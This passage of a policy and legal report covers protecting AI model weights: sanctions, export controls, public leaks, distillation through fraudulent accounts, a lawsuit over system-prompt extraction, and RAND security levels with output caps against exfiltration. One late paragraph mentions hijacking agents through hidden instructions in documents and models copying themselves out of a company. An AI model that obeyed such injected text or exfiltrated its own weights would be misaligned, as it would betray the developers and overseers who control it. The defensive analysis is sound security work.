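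The government did not use this sanctions power until February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The target was Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought hacking tools from the defense contractor's manager Peter Williams. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) states that Williams stole eight tools and that the broker advertises to customers including the Russian government. American prosecutors could imprison Williams, but the buyer was in Russia. Sanctions are usually justified by cases like this. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the beneficiaries are overseas.

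On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), citing the department's notice, reports that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists five measures against the three partnerships, the minimum the law allows. They freeze property under American jurisdiction, stop bank transfers and currency transactions under that jurisdiction, bar Americans from significant investment in the partnerships, and limit loans from American banks. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese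 Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing objected strongly.

The State Department acted two months after a judge had acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The two decisions don't conflict, because the act requires neither a jury's agreement nor proof that anyone meant to help a foreign state. But the case against the investors has been tested much less than the case against Ding. His trial produced no evidence that he passed Google's documents to MiraclePlus or anybody else, so the firm's clearest gain was its share of a young company. The act also covers only the later part of Ding's copying, because much of it took place in 2022, before the act's starting date.

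The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, because an investment firm may want foreign money and partners, whereas a small start-up selling computing services in China might never do business in dollars. The sanctions could still be useful, because a fund that saw MiraclePlus lose its American business has a reason to ask how the next founder plans to "replicate" a former employer's system.

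The act does not let the president restrict imports of goods, but technical data doesn't count as a good. An American could therefore still buy hardware from a company whose property the government has frozen, but not a subscription to its chatbot. The International Trade Commission has power over imports of hardware but not data, so the government could use both the act and the commission's power against the same company.

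### Export controls on model weights

While sanctions punish people who receive stolen material, export controls prohibit sending it abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the first rule to put model weights on its list of controlled technology. The rule covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it left out models weaker than the best published one. Developers would have needed a license to send covered weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

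The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No control written specifically for weights appears to have replaced the rule.

Unpublished weights, like most American technology, are still subject to the general export rules. A company can send them to most countries without a license, but it needs one to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, anyone on the Entity List, or a military intelligence agency in China or Russia. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret.

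For theft, these export rules matter mainly as an extra criminal charge, since a thief won't apply for a license. The withdrawn rule would have let prosecutors bring that charge against an insider who sent the most powerful models to almost any foreign buyer. Under the present rules, prosecutors have to prove something about who received the model or where it went, and they have often lacked that kind of evidence.

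### When strangers have the file

All of these measures require the owner or the government to identify who has a copy, and after a public leak like Meta's or Mistral's, anyone may have one.

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023. It gave the weights to approved researchers at universities, companies and public bodies, under a license that banned commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta sent takedown requests, but they did not stop the copying. Meta kept giving the models to researchers, and that July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

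Mistral had a smaller leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed how closely it resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not publicly demand its removal, and joked that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. Such a watermark can help a company identify which customer leaked the file, and so whom to sue for breach of contract, but it does not stop people from using or sharing the copies. Neither Meta nor Mistral appears to have sued the person responsible.

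A California appeals court faced the same problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), which concerned a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The program had spread across the internet before the owner sued. The court refused to uphold an injunction against a man who had republished it, because the information was no longer secret, even if the first person to post it had obtained it wrongfully. The court added that a posting might not destroy a secret if it was obscure or brief. An owner who gets a file taken down within an hour or two may therefore keep its rights, but will lose them if the file is already on thousands of laptops.

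The original thief remains liable after the weights are published, and so may anyone who used them before then knowing they were stolen. But if the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, an engineer with ordinary personal assets could repay only a small fraction of the loss. A court has no way to find the strangers who downloaded the weights, and no good legal ground for stopping most of them from using what is now public.

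### A company that sells and a state that doesn't

Suppose a start-up and an intelligence service, both abroad, each steal the weights of the same unreleased model. The start-up uses its copy to sell a cheap coding assistant. The intelligence service secretly runs its copy on its own machines to look for weaknesses in other countries' computer networks.

| Remedy | The start-up | The intelligence service |
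|---|---|---|
| Civil damages | Possible, if it has money or customers within a court's reach | Very unlikely, because foreign states are generally immune |
| Import ban | Only for devices that contain the weights | No product to ban |
| Entity List | Makes chips and software harder to buy | May limit how many copies it can run |
| Sanctions | Scare off investors, banks and American customers | Reach brokers and contractors more than the service |
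| Export charges | Reach the insider who sent the file, if still in the country | The same |

Immunity would probably defeat a lawsuit against the intelligence service at the start. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, could not sue Qatar for allegedly hacking his emails. American law lets people sue foreign states over their commercial activity, but the court did not regard espionage as commercial.

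Even without immunity, most of these remedies would have little effect on the service, because they threaten a company's sales, investors or access to banks. The service has no customers and gets its budget from a government. It still needs hardware, and it may rely on private firms, as the Russian government allegedly does when it buys from Operation Zero. Restrictions on chips and sanctions on those firms could raise its costs, but a service that wants the model for a few valuable operations, rather than for millions of users, could probably afford them.

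Someone also has to discover the theft. If the start-up sells access to the model, the original owner can become a customer and compare the model's answers with those of its own. If the intelligence service has the copy, the owner has nothing to test. The American government might learn of the copy through its own spying, but could be reluctant to say so in court or in a sanctions notice because that might reveal how it knew.

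## Copying a model through its public interface

Even if a company keeps its weights on guarded servers, a competitor can copy much of what the model does, because anyone with an account can question the model and save its answers. In 2026 American developers and officials repeatedly accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, but it is unclear whether trade secret law forbids it.

### How distillation works

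In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher, and keeps the good answers. It then trains the student on those answers, adjusting the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

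The reasoning a model writes before its answer is often its most valuable output for copying, because a model trained on it learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Partly for this reason, Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), several Chinese labs nevertheless obtained fuller versions of that reasoning.

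Someone who steals the weights has the original model, including abilities that nobody has thought to test. A distiller gets an imitation with different weights, doesn't learn how the developer trained the original, and still needs chips, skilled staff and a capable model to start from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged": a lab that is weak in one area can improve quickly by distilling a leading model's answers, but most distillation is fairly mundane processing of data the lab already has.

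Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects. Someone who stole the weights would have to remove the original model's safeguards, but the student doesn't inherit them, so its safety depends on its own developer.

Distillation can be very cheap. If a lab collected 100 million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $5 million. Developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions.

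### Buying answers and working backward

Trade secret law lets a competitor buy a product and take it apart. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with the known product and working backward to find the process used to make it. Under the federal statute, reverse engineering is not an "improper means" of acquiring a secret.

A distiller could argue that it never learns how the teacher model works. This is a good argument, since the owner has to identify a secret that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed, and the distiller has neither the weights nor the training recipe. The model's answers are harder to claim as a secret, because the developer sells them to anyone who pays and customers usually have no duty to keep them confidential. In the *Turret Labs* case, guarding the servers did not make the functions that users could see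 a secret.

The hidden reasoning is a more promising candidate for trade secret protection because the developer deliberately withholds it. Millions of passages of this reasoning could be very valuable to a competitor, although a single passage about a homework problem is worth little. No court appears to have ruled on whether hidden reasoning qualifies as a trade secret.

The developer must also show that the competitor used improper means. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the model's answers, so a competitor that does this may be breaking a contract. But the statute refers to breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to build a competing model doesn't oblige the customer to keep anything secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering was not an improper means even though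 a license forbade it. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

False accounts are a stronger ground for a trade secret claim, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. A lab that invents customers or uses stolen credentials has lied to get access. However, the lie doesn't make the model's answers secret, since the public can get them too. Prosecutors might do better to charge fraud over the stolen credentials, which wouldn't require proving a trade secret.

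### Millions of insurance quotes

The best precedent for treating mass extraction as improper is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife had an encrypted database of life insurers' rates, some of them not public, and let anyone look up individual quotes on its website. Its competitors collected more than 43 million quotes in four days with a bot, then used them on their own sites.

A magistrate judge first ruled for the competitors. The Eleventh Circuit held that he was wrong to reason that the quotes' public availability automatically ruled out misappropriation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2020). No single quote was a secret, but the court wrote that at some point "taking enough of them must amount to misappropriation" of the database (quoted by the law firm Fish & Richardson). Looking up quotes by hand would probably never be improper, but it might be improper to use a bot to collect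 more quotes than any person could, much as it was improper in *Christopher* to photograph DuPont's unfinished plant from the air.

Compulife won the second trial, and Judge Andrew Brasher of the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade secret judgment in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024). The judgment included about $184,000 in compensatory damages and $368,000 in punitive damages. The law firm Proskauer notes that the finding of improper means rested on how much the competitors took, which was enough to threaten Compulife's business.

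An AI company could argue that a distiller does the same thing with answers instead of quotes. But Compulife's quotes came from a stored database, and anyone with enough of them could rebuild part of it. A model generates its answers, and a distiller can't recover the weights from any number of them. The company would have to persuade a judge that the model's abilities as a whole are a secret, even though it sells the use of them.

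Using a bot is also less suspicious in the AI setting. Compulife built its website for people, whereas AI companies sell programming interfaces so that customers' software can send requests in bulk. A large legitimate customer might send millions. *Compulife* therefore helps an AI company most when it can show that the copier used false identities as well as sending many requests. The case is less helpful for proving that a trade secret existed, and it doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

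### The system prompt case that ended early

OpenEvidence's suit accusing its rival Pathway of extracting its system prompt might have answered some of these questions. OpenEvidence alleged in its complaint that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, repeatedly tried to make its medical AI tool reveal the prompt. It brought claims for trade secret theft, computer fraud and breach of contract. Lawyers and professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. Pathway argued, among other things, that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

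A company has an easier trade secret case against someone who extracts its system prompt than against someone who distills its model, because extraction yields the secret text itself. If the company trained the model to refuse requests for the prompt, it can also argue that it never offered the prompt to customers.

OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 without prejudice, Bloomberg Law reported, so it can bring the same claims again. Doximity, Pathway's new owner, asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss the related case against it, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). No ruling on that request appears to be public.

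### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer), and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as part of a longer debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

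The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in April. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

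In its September report, Anthropic gave much larger figures and accused seven labs, including SenseTime. The table lists the five labs for which it gave totals, along with daily averages calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
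| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures count traffic rather than training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu allegedly used Claude largely to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it is the accuser, and no court has tested its evidence.

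On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made their own accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work. They also said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. The government's awareness would fall well short of direction, and it would not prove the intent or knowledge that economic espionage requires.

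Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. These errors or oddities don't refute the main accusation, but a defense lawyer would use them to challenge it.

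China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

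The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate in itself, and Anthropic and the American agencies agree. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, and an American company can distill those without a fake account. The dispute is over how the Chinese companies got access, and the ministry's statement did not address the alleged fake accounts.

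No lawsuit or criminal charge over these campaigns appears to be public. One likely reason is that the law is uncertain. Another is that the accused companies are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. A suit could also force Anthropic to reveal how it detects distillers. The government could consider sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, but that law also requires the theft of a trade secret.

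### Secrecy for a model on sale

A developer can completely prevent this kind of copying only by not selling access to the model. Anthropic says that every campaign it found targeted models available to the general public, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not publicly available. But developers need revenue from their models to fund the next ones, so most valuable models will eventually go on sale.

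Developers can make a model's answers less useful to a distiller. Besides summarizing Claude's reasoning, Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation and can require suspicious customers to verify their identity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early results, distillers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest, while the filters could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. If those figures hold up, the measures have achieved more than any lawsuit has. They might also help Anthropic show in court that it took reasonable measures to keep Claude's reasoning secret, though they would not make the ordinary answers secret.

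A distiller can respond to a model's safeguards by switching to a model with weaker ones. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The American agencies want developers to share information about suspected campaigns, which would make switching harder. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but honest customers flagged by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing why.

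Distillation makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable, because a competitor can get part of what it wants by querying the model. But the distiller has to wait until the model is on sale, then collect its answers and train on them. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. An intelligence service still needs the weights if it wants a model before its release, or wants the exact model rather than an imitation.

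## Security that would stop a capable thief

Anyone who wants a model's weights, rather than an imitation, has to get them off the owner's servers. The security needed to prevent that depends on the thief. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes and described the security that would probably stop each one. AI developers and security researchers have since adopted its scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 to SL5.

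### Five classes of attacker

RAND defined each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, encryption, a record of who opened the weights |
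| SL2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, hardware login keys |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A few central copies, approval by more than one person, active monitoring |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep the weights encrypted |
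| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material |

RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either takes similar resources. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files for his own start-up, would belong in that class. An engineer working for an intelligence service would be harder to stop, because the service could supply tools and money. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. A company can therefore face a serious attack from a state without being one of that state's top priorities.

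The higher levels also require more layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An attacker with a one in five chance of breaking each layer would get through two independent layers 4% of the time and four less than 0.2% of the time. But layers often share administrators or suppliers, so the real benefit is smaller.

These levels are expert estimates, drawn largely from 32 interviews. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. No public test could settle the question, since intelligence services don't disclose their failed attempts to steal from companies.

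### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND listed 38 routes that an attacker could use and found real examples of most of them. It grouped them into nine categories:

- running malicious code
- stealing login details
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software
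- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Some of these routes are cheap, such as a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 routes are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for the first two groups may never have considered them.

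Spending more on one category of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, since excellent protection against hackers is little help if an engineer can carry out a disk. The trade secret cases mostly involve insiders, who more often acted for themselves than for a state that had recruited them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that planned its security around court cases would therefore be preparing for the easier attacks.

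### What the companies promise

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such commitments are voluntary. The frameworks typically require stronger security as models become more dangerous, but they differ considerably in which thieves they cover.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to its new model, Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers the standard should stop. The list includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees", but it includes only those state programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so the standard did not cover a state that singled out Anthropic. In a revision that same month, Anthropic also excluded employees who had lasting access to the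 systems that process weights, or who could request it.

Those employees are best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover them, since its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard, strong enough to stop states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The reviewers complained that Anthropic had only vaguely estimated its spending on containment and should have set a number.

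In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so under this framework Google DeepMind would not have to protect a model from its own staff even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company also said that how far it followed the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

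OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for layered defenses, restricted access and independent audits once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. It does not tie these controls to RAND's levels or specify which insiders and states they should stop, so an outsider can't easily judge whether OpenAI has met its own standard.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. That may be too high, given whom Anthropic excluded. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company.

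RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A nonprofit task force is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that doesn't commit their employers to anything. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would require them to start work on buildings and chips years earlier.

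Companies may not be able to achieve this security alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle.

### Controls on the weights file

#### Few copies

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another place to attack, and the weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve any new copy, such as one for a new data center. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

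Most researchers can query or fine-tune the model through software that never reveals the weights. This also protects the company if a hacker takes over a researcher's account, because the hacker gets only the same limited access.

#### Approval by two people

If sensitive actions require two people, a thief has to recruit or deceive both. If one employee in a hundred would help, two chosen at random would both be willing only once in 10,000 times. A thief would have better odds by choosing whom to approach. At TSMC, two engineers allegedly helped a former colleague photograph documents, and employees at Google reportedly swiped badges for one another. Requiring two people also gives little protection if one of them approves every request without reading it.

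Companies can make the second approval harder to fake. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, and requiring someone from the most heavily vetted group to take part in any operation on the weights. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the software that handles weights take effect. The delay would prevent an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers from proposing a change, approving it and having it take effect while everyone else was asleep.

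#### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip.

The chip creates a secret key that never leaves it. Before receiving the weights, the chip provides a signed record of its identity and the software it is running. If the sender verifies the record, it releases the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them internally, runs the model and returns only the answer. An administrator with full control of the rest of the server would see only encrypted data.

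RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed this was an important next step. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among their priorities for AI security and ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Current chips fall short of SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. Fixing this will take years because chipmakers have to build these protections in from the start.

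#### Software that someone has checked

A protected chip is little use if it will run a thief's program, so at the higher levels, the machines that hold weights run only software that the company has tested and signed. Testing is difficult because harmless-looking code can be dangerous. RAND's example is a function that reads a single weight from a chosen position. Running it once reveals almost nothing, but someone who ran it a trillion times could rebuild a model with a trillion weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out, and that current chips cannot prevent this.

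### A limit on outgoing data

All these controls could fail against an attack that nobody foresaw. A cap on how much data can leave the building would still work, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. RAND suggests enforcing the cap in hardware at SL4, for instance with cables that can't carry data any faster. Hackers can't replace these remotely, as they could change a software setting.

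A model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each makes a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring the whole file would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 93 days at one megabit per second. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 is much stricter, at no more than about 5% of the file's size a year, or roughly 13,000 bits per second for this model.

| Speed of the connection | Whole file (1 terabyte) | File compressed to a tenth | Training recipe of three pages |
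|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 2 years | 6 seconds |

The third column accounts for a thief who compresses the weights and accepts a somewhat worse model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per weight may be enough if the thief can retrain the model afterward. That would make the file in this example eight times smaller. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. A tenfold reduction would shorten the transfer at one megabit per second from 93 days to about nine, and a company might not notice it in time.

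The company also has to cap the total amount of data that all users together can remove. RAND suggests that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove the whole file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months, or in two months after compressing the file tenfold. Both rates are far above the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a safe total.

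Serving customers makes the limit harder to apply. If a million people each received 1,000 words a day from the model, the answers would total about six gigabytes a day, or roughly 2.2 terabytes a year. That is more than 40 times what the 5% rule allows. The company could spread its customers over 40 data centers, but it would then have to guard 40 copies of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

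Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress the answers and set a tighter cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the strongest model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply outside the protected area. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, and reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

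*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. That seems right for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because its output is small and its theft could do the most damage. A popular chatbot would probably need a limit loose enough that the company would also have to watch for unusual traffic. Upload limits cover only the network, so guards still have to stop people from carrying out a disk.

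### Why the limit does little for a training recipe

Three pages of text come to about nine kilobytes, which a thief could send out in six seconds even under the strictest limit in the table. No company could set the limit low enough to prevent this without also stopping its researchers from sending email. An engineer could also remember the main points and would not need to send anything.

Such a recipe can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They list 44 ways to steal such knowledge, including six that RAND's study of weights left out, such as questioning employees in casual conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the 44, because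 these depend more on careless staff than on the attacker's skill.

A company can't lock away knowledge that its staff need, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing it up. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments, each with its own list of authorized people. At the fourth, it encrypts each compartment separately so that no single insider can collect all the secrets. Google fell far short of this if, as Ding's lawyers said, more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents he took.

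Dividing knowledge limits what one thief can take, but it doesn't protect what that thief already knows. It also hinders research, because a person who understands both the data and the architecture may see an improvement that two specialists would miss.

### Where the legal measures fall on RAND's scale

The measures that courts accept as reasonable are mostly near the bottom of RAND's scale. RAND did not rate individual measures, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from its descriptions of attackers. Confidentiality markings and exit procedures come from the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which uses a parallel scale for training methods and similar know-how.

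| Measure | Level at which it appears | Whom it would stop | Who would get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | SL3, as a signed warning about the consequences | Honest staff who might be careless | Anyone willing to break a promise, and all outsiders |
| Badges and guards | SL2 | Strangers who walk in | Employees, hackers and recruited insiders |
| Passwords and limited access | SL1 | Amateurs, and some better hackers if logins also need a hardware key | Insiders with access, and skilled hackers |
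| Access logs | SL1 | Nobody, unless someone is watching them | Anyone who finishes before the company checks |
| Confidentiality markings | Level 3 for know-how | Staff who didn't know a document was secret | Every deliberate thief |
| Exit procedures | Level 2 for know-how | Departing staff who kept files by mistake | Anyone who copied files earlier and lies about it |

A company could adopt all six measures and still be at about SL2. Motorola's security in Hanjuan Jin's case met the legal test but would not have reached SL3, which calls for active monitoring and tight limits on what even authorized staff can copy.

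The controls that work best against a capable thief, such as capping outgoing data and requiring two people to approve a download, have hardly come up in court. No judge in these cases asked whether an owner had them. A company that adopted them would easily show that it took its secrets seriously, but it would have far more security than it needs to win a lawsuit.

Agreements and prosecutions also depend on the thief having something to lose. AI companies now give access to internal code and systems to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent can't go to prison or forfeit stock. An attacker might take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, or the agent might act against the company because of how it was trained. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out of the company as a kind of insider. Their draft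 has no controls specifically for such models, but they expect most of the defenses against states to help. For example, a cap on outgoing data limits agents as well as people.

### What security costs in research speed

The lower levels cost little beyond what a well-run technology company already spends. From SL4 upward, security changes how people work. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the most sensitive weights. They would have to submit each program for testing and signing first. The weights would stay in one building, and any large transfer to another building would be made on an encrypted disk. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

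Safety research would also suffer. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need full access to the weights, and so fail even its SL3 requirements. A company could let a few people use these tools in a sealed room, but fewer researchers could then look for problems in the model.

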